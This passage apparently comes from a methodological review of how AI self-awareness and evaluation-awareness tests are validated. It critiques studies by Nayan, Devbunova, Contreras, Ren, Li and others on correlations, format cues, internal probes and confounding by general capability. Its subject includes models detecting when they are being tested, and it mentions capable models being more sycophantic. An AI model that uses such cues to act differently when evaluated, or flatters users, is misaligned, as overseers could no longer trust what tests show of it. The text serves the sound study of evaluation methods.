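These intervals assume that the models are independent, but the seven families in Nayan and colleagues' list come from only four developers (Meta, Google, Alibaba and Microsoft). The Qwen3 models also appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off. Both runs use the same trained network, and their transcript scores are nearly identical (0.701 and 0.714 for the 14-billion-parameter model, 0.682 and 0.675 for the 8-billion one).

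A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 35 models come from seven families of five, and that scores within a family correlate 0.70 on each of two tests. If the tests are in fact unrelated, the number of independent models that would give an equally precise correlation is:

35 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.70 × 0.70) = 35 ÷ 2.96 = 12

The 4 is the number of relatives each model has. With 12 independent models, the interval around −0.18 would run from about −0.68 to 0.44. The upper end is close to the 0.45 correlation between the two self-awareness tests in the invented chimpanzee matrix, so the tests here could agree about as well as those two.

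Similarities between models in the same family can also make test scores correlate across all models when they don't correlate within families. Differences between sites can do the same in ape studies. To check for this, a tester could subtract each family's average from its models' scores, as Völter and colleagues did for their two sanctuaries, or leave out one family at a time and see whether the correlation changes.

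Training can distort correlations between AI tests, as age can in studies of children. Instruction tuning raised transcript scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, so mixing tuned and untuned models could create a correlation or hide one. Nayan and colleagues report that their strong correlation held among the tuned models. The near-zero correlations need the same check before anyone concludes that the tests are unrelated.

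### Crossing format with context

A model can often recognise a test by its format alone. Benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, tend to have numbered options and formal wording, while real users write more casually. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose with a two-by-two design, which put both test prompts and real-use prompts into benchmark and casual formats.

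Consider two invented models, one that responds only to format and one that responds only to context. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each would call a test:

| Prompt | Responds to format | Responds to context |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 90% | 90% |
| Real use, casual format | 10% | 10% |
| Test, casual format | 10% | 90% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 90% | 10% |

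An ordinary dataset contains mostly the first two kinds of prompt, on which the models are indistinguishable. Both have an area under the curve of (1 + 0.90 − 0.10) ÷ 2, or 0.90. In a dataset with equal numbers of all four kinds, the model that responds to context still scores 0.90. The model that responds to format labels half of the tests and half of the real prompts as tests, so it scores 0.50.

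Nayan and colleagues gave their models the 5,733 prompts in Devbunova's dataset. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on the transcripts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, down from 0.644. Both models were right on over 90% of tests in benchmark format but almost never right on real-use prompts in the same format. They labeled nearly everything that looked like a benchmark as a test, so their transcript scores probably came largely from detecting format. The drop in scores is weaker evidence of this, because the two datasets also differ in content and a whole conversation may contain more clues than one prompt.

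Some models scored well below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. Phi-4-mini-instruct, for example, scored 0.329, so it was responding to something in the prompts. A model that relied on benchmark format would score below 0.5 if that format were more common among the real-use prompts than among the tests.

The highest format-controlled score was 0.622, from Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, and the next highest listed was 0.554. Models that small scored close to chance on the transcripts. Gemma's top score among 32 models may be partly luck, but it fits the lack of correlation between the two tests.

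A low score on this dataset does not necessarily mean that a model lacks evaluation awareness, because a multiple-choice question pasted in by a real user may be impossible to tell from a benchmark question by its text. The human score of 0.819 is for the transcripts, so it does not show how well anyone could do on the crossed prompts. A tester who uses this design should have people attempt those prompts too.

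### Rewording the question

Even with the same questions, small changes in wording affected the models' answers. When Nayan and colleagues replaced the oversight questions with neutral paraphrases, accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models. When they instead asked for step-by-step reasoning and an answer in JSON, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct became 98 percentage points more accurate on real-use questions and 75.5 points less accurate on test questions, because it had almost stopped saying that it was being tested. Its overall accuracy rose by 11 points, so someone who looked only at the total might have mistaken the change for better evaluation awareness.

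A fixed tendency to answer yes or no causes this problem, so testers should report accuracy on tests and on real use separately. They should also check that rewording a prompt does not change the right answer. One reworded version began by telling the model that it was being tested in a simulated conversation. Gemma-3-12B-Instruct then correctly identified 47 percentage points more of the test questions but 51.5 points fewer of the real-use ones. The scoring counted the extra "test" answers to real-use questions as errors, even though a model that believed its instructions would give them.

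Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a multitrait-multimethod framework in which paraphrases, assigned personas and translations are the methods. If a model's answers change a lot in translation but little under paraphrase, for example, they would attribute the change to the language rather than to general instability. This is a useful way to organise checks, but paraphrases are such similar methods that agreement between them is closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum. Even if a self-awareness test gives stable results under paraphrasing, those results still need to agree with a test that does not rely on answers to questions.

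### Looking inside the model

An internal probe is a simple classifier trained to identify which prompts are tests from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Because the probe doesn't use the model's answers, it is unaffected by any tendency to say yes, but it can learn format as easily as a model can. Devbunova found that probes trained on the usual contrast between benchmarks and chat mostly tracked format, and failed to generalise when the format no longer matched the context.

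Nayan and colleagues argue that the information remains in the model's activations even when its answers get worse. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations for the original oversight questions. On reworded questions outside the training set, the probe's area under the curve was at least 0.98, while the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%.

This is good evidence that rewording changed the answers more than the information inside the model, but weaker evidence that the model represents being tested. The rewordings added instructions before or after each question, so the probe could still use differences in subject or phrasing between the two sets of questions. The result also depended on the type of probe, since a simpler one based on the difference between average activations stayed near chance.

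The format-controlled prompts are a harder test for probes. In ten Gemma models, the best probe for each model scored between 0.631 and 0.752, higher than any model's own judgements. But the researchers had picked each best probe from between 25 and 47 layers, the successive stages of processing in the network. Each model's average score across layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. Picking the best layer inflates the score unless the tester then calculates it on separate prompts.

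### Self-description and behaviour in 25 models

The tests in these comparisons mostly concern what a model can tell about its situation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) instead tested whether models describe their own habits accurately. Earlier studies had used human personality questionnaires, so a poor match with behaviour might have meant only that human traits do not suit language models. Contreras wrote 240 statements about model behaviours, such as adding unrequested context, and had 25 models from 17 developers rate how well each statement described them. Each model rated every statement 30 times, in fresh conversations.

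The ratings formed five scales:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with them
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution and refusal
- boldness: originality and confidence
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of help

The questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks. Its internal consistency was at least 0.93 on every scale, and the models' scores from the first 15 rounds correlated at 0.965 or higher with their scores from the last 15.

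To see how the models behaved, Contreras gave each of them 20 everyday requests, five times each. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses for the same five traits, and three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
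| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' own descriptions matched neither. The 95% interval for the average correlation between self-report and human ratings is −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable human ratings do not explain the weak correlation. For guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.62 and the self-reports were almost perfectly stable, so the correlation could have reached about 0.78, but it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

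Verbosity was the partial exception, but its interval also includes zero (−0.18 to 0.70), and the models' self-ratings of verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote.

Contreras uses the name multitrait-multimethod matrix for a different set of correlations, those between the five scales and the traits in a standard human personality questionnaire. The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Models answered both questionnaires by rating themselves on the same five-point scale, so this table compares different traits using essentially one method. The comparison of self-reports, human ratings and AI judges is much closer to what Campbell and Fiske intended.

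Self-report does badly by their criteria. Two different self-reported traits, deference and guardedness, correlated at −0.64, far more strongly than self-report correlated with human ratings of any one trait. Agreement also disappeared when the form of the questions changed. Contreras wrote 60 more items, each with a scenario and four possible responses, and the model chose the response it would give. Scores on these items correlated −0.07 on average with ratings of the direct statements about the same tendencies.

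The AI judges are a less independent check than the human raters because they are language models, like the models describing themselves. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.042) and would not remain so after correction for testing five traits. If the difference is real, the self-reports and the judges' ratings may reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The judges' verbosity ratings also followed word count much more closely than people's did (0.87 compared with 0.44).

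Twenty-five models are too few for a precise result on any single trait, and some come from the same developer. Contreras recalculated the correlations 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. The correlation for verbosity ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, and no correlation of 0.20 or more changed sign. The choice of requests may matter more. On the four requests designed to bring out caution, self-reported guardedness correlated at 0.35 with human ratings, although the interval still included zero. A fair test of self-report should use many more requests relevant to each trait.

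These results are strong evidence that a model's self-description can be stable but inaccurate. They are weaker evidence about what each model knows about itself, because the correlations depend on how the models rank against each other. To rate its own caution correctly on a five-point scale, a model would need some idea of how cautious other models are, which it could not learn from its own states. It might know quite well which requests it tends to refuse and still rate itself too high or too low. Asking each model to predict its own response to particular requests would avoid this problem.

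### Validity claims based only on questionnaires

Earlier work had reached more favourable conclusions by comparing questionnaires with each other. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), later extended to 18 models, gave each model two questionnaires on the same five human personality traits, one with 300 items and one with 44. For the best models, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average. Same-trait correlations also exceeded correlations between different traits by about 0.5, which met the study's standard for discriminant validity.

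The individuals in this analysis were prompts, not models. The researchers combined 50 short biographies with five introductions and five ways of presenting the answers to create 1,250 simulated respondents for each model. They told the model to answer in line with the biography, which might mention a favourite food or a job at an animal shelter. They gave both questionnaires to the same 1,250 respondents. The correlation of 0.90 means that when a change of prompt made a model sound more outgoing on one questionnaire, it also did so on the other. This is evidence that the model played its parts consistently, but not that it has a personality of its own or can describe it.

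High agreement between questionnaires is also compatible with very little validity. Imagine two questionnaires that each owe 80% of the variation in their scores to the trait and 20% to chance. Now imagine two that owe 20% to the trait, 60% to a habit of answering questionnaires about it in a certain way, and 20% to chance. Suppose too that a good measure of behaviour owes 80% of its variation to the trait and 20% to chance. The expected correlations are:

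| Comparison | Mostly trait | Mostly habit |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with questionnaire | 0.80 | 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 |
| Questionnaire with behaviour | √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.80 | √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.40 |

The first row is the same in both cases, so adding similar questionnaires could not reveal the difference. Measuring more traits by questionnaire would reveal only habits that affect all of them, such as a preference for high numbers, because these would make different traits correlate. A habit specific to one trait, such as always claiming to be cautious, would raise agreement between questionnaires about caution without affecting the other correlations, so the test would appear to have both convergent and discriminant validity.

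In one experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues went beyond questionnaires and found that personalities assigned in the prompt affected the social media posts that models wrote. A test of self-knowledge would instead have to compare a model's description of itself with behaviour that the tester had not specified.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, used a single 13-item questionnaire about product recommendations and shopping on Amazon. They gave it 500 times to each of four older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and concluded that the answers generally met the criteria for convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity. They based convergent validity on correlations between answers to similar items. To get varied answers, the researchers chose the first answer at random, then showed the model all its previous answers before each new question.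 A model that keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones would produce such correlations without having any lasting attitude.

The evidence for predictive validity in this study also comes from within the questionnaire. Answers about whether recommendations are useful and easy to use explained between 18% and 44% of the variation in answers about future purchases, but there were no actual purchases to check those answers against.

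## Checking an AI test against general capability

Two self-awareness tests for language models may agree only because some models are better than others at almost everything. General capability is the factor common to models' scores on many benchmarks, and it is the AI counterpart of general cognitive ability in apes and children. It is easier to measure in models than in animals, because a model can take a dozen benchmarks without tiring and its scores are often already public.

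### Building a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They collected scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense for 26 chat models and, separately, for 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text. They put the scores on a common scale and calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models. A model's value on this component is its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

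The component explained 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores. This is about what one would expect from 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675, the figure Ren and colleagues report:

(1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12 = 0.70

Applying the formula used earlier for the ape battery to the same average gives a reliability of about 0.96 for a capability score based on all 12 benchmarks, compared with only about 0.75 for the battery. In the earlier example of two tests that share nothing but ability, correcting with the more reliable score would leave a spurious correlation of about 0.04 instead of 0.19.

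Ren and colleagues measured only the correlation with capability. To find out what else a self-awareness test measures, a tester has to remove the common factor. The tester fits a straight line that predicts models' test scores from their capability scores, then subtracts each model's predicted score from its actual score. A model that scores 70 when models of its capability typically score 62 has a remainder of 8. Doing the same for another self-awareness test and correlating the two sets of remainders gives the partial correlation described earlier.

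Suppose the new test correlates 0.80 with capability, the other self-awareness test correlates 0.50 with it, and the two tests correlate 0.55 with each other. The remainders then correlate 0.29. With 40 independent models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.56, so the tester could not rule out that capability explains all of the agreement.

The second self-awareness test is essential because the scores left after correcting a single test for capability also reflect chance and the test's format. Those remainders can be large even if the test doesn't measure self-awareness. The tester should also leave both self-awareness tests out of the capability score, or the correction will remove part of what they measure.

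### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2024, between models' scores on their Situational Awareness Dataset and the same models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects. The dataset is the source of the questions about developer oversight discussed earlier. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), and tests models through both question answering and instruction following.

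The evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the correlation as moderate and treats it as a reason to doubt that the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. It also criticises studies in this area for mixing up calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and real self-modelling without adequate evidence of discriminant validity.

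A moderate correlation with one benchmark is hard to interpret. Suppose a purported awareness test and MMLU each correlate 0.80 with general capability and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other will be 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that the awareness test measured much besides capability, when the rest was only error. Using a capability score from many benchmarks reduces this problem.

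Laine and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models from which developers had made them. They reported that the chat models did better on the dataset but not on tests of general knowledge, so general knowledge cannot explain the improvement. But chat training teaches a model to follow instructions and to describe itself as an AI assistant, and either could raise its score on the dataset.

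### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren and colleagues' results show how easily a test can measure capability under another name. They scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant safer behaviour. These are some of the correlations for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
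| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising stronger models | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure capability. They count correlations below 0.40 as low, but a correlation of 0.40 among 26 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.68, so the cut-off should not be used to decide whether to keep a test.

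A strong negative correlation also counts against a test's independence from capability. For example, more capable models were more sycophantic, so one could predict a model's sycophancy fairly well from its capability score. A check of a self-awareness test should therefore consider the size of the correlation as well as its sign.

The way a test is scored can matter as much as its questions. Ren and colleagues measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU. The result correlated 0.955 with accuracy when they used the Brier score, a common measure, but only 0.20 when they used calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 90% has a calibration error of zero, and so does a model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. But in the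 simple version of the Brier score for right and wrong answers, where lower is better, the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, only because the first is more accurate.

Ren and colleagues recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They also warned developers against presenting capability gains as safety gains, citing accuracy on part of BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Two years later, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reported that BBQ accuracy was often the only measure of bias in commercial model releases.

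### AwarenessBench and the claim of a distinct capability

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim than Laine and colleagues did, concluding in *AwarenessBench* that awareness is a capability distinct from language modelling and reasoning. Their benchmark has 14,381 samples covering 15 functions, which they group into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. A model's total is the average of its scores in these four areas. The 18 models they tested had totals from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100.

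They compared the totals with two measures of general ability. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. They argue that awareness is distinct because models with similar results on these measures can have very different awareness totals. Their main example is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which have almost the same Chatbot Arena rating but, they say, differ by 24.2 points in awareness.

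That figure must be wrong if the reported range is right, because the highest and lowest totals are only 20.3 points apart. In the appendix, where totals are based on 11 of the 15 functions, the two models differ by 17.0 points.

Even a correct figure for one pair would be weak evidence, since 18 models form 153 pairs and some will differ a lot. The awareness totals have a standard deviation of 6.5. If they correlated 0.80 with Chatbot Arena ratings, about one in 20 pairs with identical ratings would still differ by 11 points or more. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of capability, and its ratings correlated 0.62 with the capability score in Ren and colleagues' data. Even a test that measured capability perfectly and nothing else might correlate only about 0.62 with those ratings, so an imperfect correlation does little to show that awareness is distinct from capability.

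GPQA-Diamond has a different problem, because all 198 of its questions are also in AwarenessBench. Two of the functions, meta-evaluation and knowledge boundary, share a set of 453 questions made up of those 198 and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, another very hard test. These two functions make up about 15% of the total. The overlap probably raises the correlation with GPQA-Diamond, which would make awareness look less distinct from general capability. It also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the scoring of both functions lets accuracy on the shared questions count as awareness.

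### When a right answer counts as self-knowledge

To measure knowledge boundary, Li and colleagues have a model answer a question, then ask in a separate conversation whether it could answer that question. The model gets credit if it was right and says yes, or if it was wrong and says no. A model that always says yes therefore scores 0.90 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.30 if it is right 30% of the time. The difference comes entirely from accuracy, because neither score reflects any ability to tell what the model knows.

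A model that always says no would get the reverse. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions from GPQA-Diamond and 10% of those from Humanity's Last Exam correctly, or 41% overall. It would score 0.41 by always saying yes and 0.59 by always saying no. Choosing yes or no by coin toss would score 0.50 on average, whatever the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues give the random baseline as 20.2 out of 100, which is close to the chance of guessing the right answer to a science question but much too low for this score.

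The appendix has a table of the actual models' scores. It covers the 11 functions that Li and colleagues also gave to people, and only one of these, knowledge boundary, belongs to self-awareness. The table's self-awareness scores therefore appear to be knowledge-boundary scores. The 18 models average 41, and 13 of them score below 50, so most did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. That would happen if models said they could answer most of the questions, including many they got wrong.

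A better score would be the share of right answers for which the model says yes, minus the share of wrong answers for which it says yes. A model that always says yes would then score zero, as would one that always says no or tosses a coin.

Meta-evaluation has the same problem in a less obvious form. The score is 1 minus the calibration error, so greater accuracy can raise the score of an overconfident model, though not that of a model whose confidence already matches its results. A model that always reports 95% confidence scores 0.45 if it is right 40% of the time and 0.75 if it is right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues found little correlation between calibration error and accuracy on MMLU, but that may not hold for much harder questions on which many models are overconfident. A tester could check by correlating models' meta-evaluation scores with their accuracy on the same 453 questions.

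### Correlating a function with a total that contains it

Li and colleagues correlated each function with the awareness total. Most correlations were positive, but a score tends to correlate with any total that includes it. In the appendix table's data for 18 models, metacognition correlates 0.50 with the total but only 0.28 with the average of the other three areas. Self-awareness correlates 0.82 with the total and 0.56 with the average of the others.

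Two functions correlated negatively with the total, even though each contributes to it, so their correlations with the rest of the benchmark must be even more negative. Li and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a sign that models get worse at monitoring their own thinking and keeping a stable self-image as their overall awareness increases, but simpler explanations are possible.

One of the two functions is meta-monitoring. The model solves a reasoning problem that includes irrelevant conditions, then lists the conditions it used. Li and colleagues score the list only if the answer was right, so each model is scored on a different set of problems. Suppose a weak model solves 100 easy problems and averages 0.80 on its lists. A strong model averages 0.85 on the same problems, but also solves 100 hard ones and averages 0.65 on those. Its overall score is 0.75, lower than the weak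 model's, even though it averaged higher on the problems they both solved. Scoring all models only on the problems that all of them solved would remove this effect.

The other function is self-image. Li and colleagues asked each of 52 questions, such as what the model's favourite ice cream flavour is, ten times in separate conversations. The score for a question is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, are the same. A model that says vanilla ten times scores 1, and one that says vanilla five times and chocolate five times scores 0.50. A model could score highly because its answers to any open question vary little, whether or not it has a stable self-image. To check this, the tester could ask the same model ten times to name a person's favourite flavour, or any flavour, and see whether the answers are just as consistent.

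With 18 models, a correlation also has to be above about 0.47 or below about -0.47 to be significant at the 5% level. The real threshold is higher because the models come from five developers, and two of the 18 are the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

### What the four areas have in common

The same table can be used to calculate how the four areas correlate with each other:

| | Metacognition | Self-awareness | Social awareness |
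|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.15 | | |
| Social awareness | 0.29 | 0.74 | |
| Situational awareness | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Metacognition and self-awareness have the lowest correlation of the six (0.15, 95% interval about −0.34 to 0.58). They should be closely related, since both concern the model's knowledge of itself and part of the metacognition score comes from the same 453 questions as the self-awareness score. Self-awareness correlates most strongly with social awareness (0.74, interval 0.42 to 0.90), which is tested with puzzles about other people's beliefs, implied meanings, customs and social cues. A test of the difference between these two correlations gives a *p*-value of about 0.01 if the models are treated as independent.

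These results fail Campbell and Fiske's comparison between measures of related and unrelated traits. The most likely reason is that the knowledge-boundary score mostly reflects accuracy, and models that are good at science questions are also good at puzzles about people. The metacognition score is also problematic because it averages three functions, two of which correlate negatively with most others in the benchmark. These data give little support for a common awareness distinct from general capability.

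They do not rule out such a capability. To test for it, Li and colleagues would need a capability score from benchmarks that share no questions with theirs, and would have to remove its effect from each function's score before comparing the functions. They would also need newer models, because the 18 models date from March 2024 to August 2025 and awareness scores may relate differently to capability in their successors.

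### Fifty-six benchmarks without a correction for general ability

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on many more benchmarks, 56 in all, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. The groups covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias. None covered self-awareness, but the methods would work for it. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

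Benchmarks of different capabilities often correlated as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often correlated weakly. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, which supports Ren and colleagues' earlier finding.

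The researchers also compared individual answers on pairs of benchmarks. They hid a fifth of the answers, then predicted them using either a single ability per model for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict the hidden answers much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. Separate abilities improved the area under the curve by only 0.011 for reasoning and knowledge, but by 0.062 for refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

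Desai and colleagues used a relabelling test to check individual doubtful benchmarks. They took a benchmark's average correlation with tests of a rival concept, ignoring the sign, and subtracted its average correlation with tests of its own concept. BBQ accuracy is labelled as a measure of bias. With reasoning as the rival concept, the difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy looks more like a test of reasoning than of bias. A self-awareness test that correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other self-awareness tests would be suspect for the same reason.

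Scoring format complicates all of these comparisons. When the researchers divided benchmarks into those scored by another language model and all others, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks far better than a shared concept did. If a new self-awareness test is scored by a language model, the capability score should include some benchmarks scored that way too. Otherwise, two self-awareness tests may still agree after the correction for capability because they share a type of judge.

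Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses of discriminant validity do not control for general ability, which may drive performance on many benchmarks. They suggest that future work remove the first principal component from each benchmark. This could considerably weaken the correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, and might reveal differences that general ability now hides. It would also help show whether the safety benchmarks that track capability measure anything else. The researchers have released their data, so someone with a new self-awareness test could give it to some of the same models and run this analysis without rerunning the other benchmarks.

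### Separating capability from model size

Removing the first component treats everything that models' scores have in common as one ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor is partly a stand-in for model size. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems including logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and object counting. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters, so size explains some of the agreement but far from all of it.

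Kearns then compared several latent-variable models. Unlike principal component analysis, these models allow each task its own error, so a quirk in one task's wording does not have to count as a difference in capability. In an ordinary version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In his preferred version, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. That version assumes that an AI model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

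The disappearance of the dominant factor, which Kearns presents as an advantage of his model, seems to come from the S-shaped curve and not from the treatment of size. When he used the curve without including size, the largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same as before. In the preferred version, size still explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three largest factors. His model therefore separates capabilities from the peculiarities of individual tasks, but the capabilities are not independent of size.

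The practical benefit is also uncertain. Kearns tested whether his capability estimates could predict scores on a task he had left out. They predicted better than estimates based on principal components for 12 of the 19 tasks, and their average error was lower (1.16 versus 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). The choice between the two methods may therefore make little difference to a tester who just wants a capability score to control for.

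Model size alone is a poor control. In Kearns's data, it explained 52% of the variation in scores on the task it predicted best and only 12% on the one it predicted worst. Training compute is more informative because it also reflects how much text the model learned from. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, it correlated 0.965 with the capability score. But developers often don't publish it, and it doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. Nayan and colleagues found one strong correlation between evaluation-awareness tests, and it remained after they controlled for size. They would need a capability score from a broad set of other benchmarks to find out whether general capability explains it.

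## Checking an AI test against language skill, training text and trained self-description

Correcting for general capability does not remove every way in which a language model could describe itself correctly without introspection. Two equally capable models may still differ in what they have read about language models and in how their developers trained them to describe themselves. Each remaining explanation needs its own control:

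| How the model could get the answer | Control |
|---|---|
| It has read about models like itself | Ask about a fact that no training text contains, such as a change the tester has just made inside the model |
| Its developer trained it to say so | Compare versions of the same model that had different training |
| It infers the answer from text it can see | Check whether a second model, or a simple classifier, does as well with the same text |

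### Imitating human accounts of inner processes

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training text. A model with better language skills might write a more convincing account without knowing any more about itself.

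They then asked an older Gemini model about its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The user sets the temperature for each conversation, so the model cannot have learned its value in training. At a low temperature, the model correctly estimated that the setting was low, because its responses had been consistent and accurate. At a high temperature, it wrote erratically and did not give a correct estimate.

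Comșa and Shanahan count a model's correct estimate of its own temperature as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate. But anyone who read the same text could make the same inference. A tester should also ask another model to estimate the temperature from that text. If it does equally well, the test measures skill at reading text rather than access to an internal state.

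### Comparing a model's predictions with a second model's

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, built an experiment around this kind of comparison. They asked a model to predict one property of its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as the second character or whether it would favour a short-term option. They then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation to check the prediction.

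Models were poor at this without practice, so the researchers trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both models then made predictions about six datasets that they had not seen in this training, without any step-by-step reasoning. This table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
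|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. GPT-4o's greater capability cannot explain this, because Llama was still better at predicting itself. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

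To check whether models were repeating a memorised description of themselves, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, 35.4% of its predictions matched its new behaviour and 21.7% matched the old. A memorised description would have matched the old behaviour better.

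The ability was narrow. Models could not predict properties of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5%. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most of the Situational Awareness Dataset, so there is little evidence of convergent validity.

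Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its response internally and then report the requested property. This would explain the failures with longer responses, which are harder to simulate. It would also make success less impressive, because a model could work out its response when asked, as in the earlier £50 example.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise the further objection that a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, which alone could help it predict itself. For example, one model might usually name Fuji when asked for a mountain, and another might name Everest. If each gives its own usual answer when asked to predict any model, it will predict itself well and the other badly, without any special access to its own states. Training on the other model's behaviour should reduce the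 problem, but might not eliminate it.

### Controlling for similarity

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave them no extra training. They measured each model's preferences in two ways. The direct measure was which of two sentences or words the model assigned a higher probability. The other was the model's answer to a question such as which sentence was better English.

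If a model has privileged access, meaning access to its own states that others lack, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The most similar model was a copy that differed only in its random starting weights. For other pairs, the researchers measured similarity by correlating the two models' probabilities.

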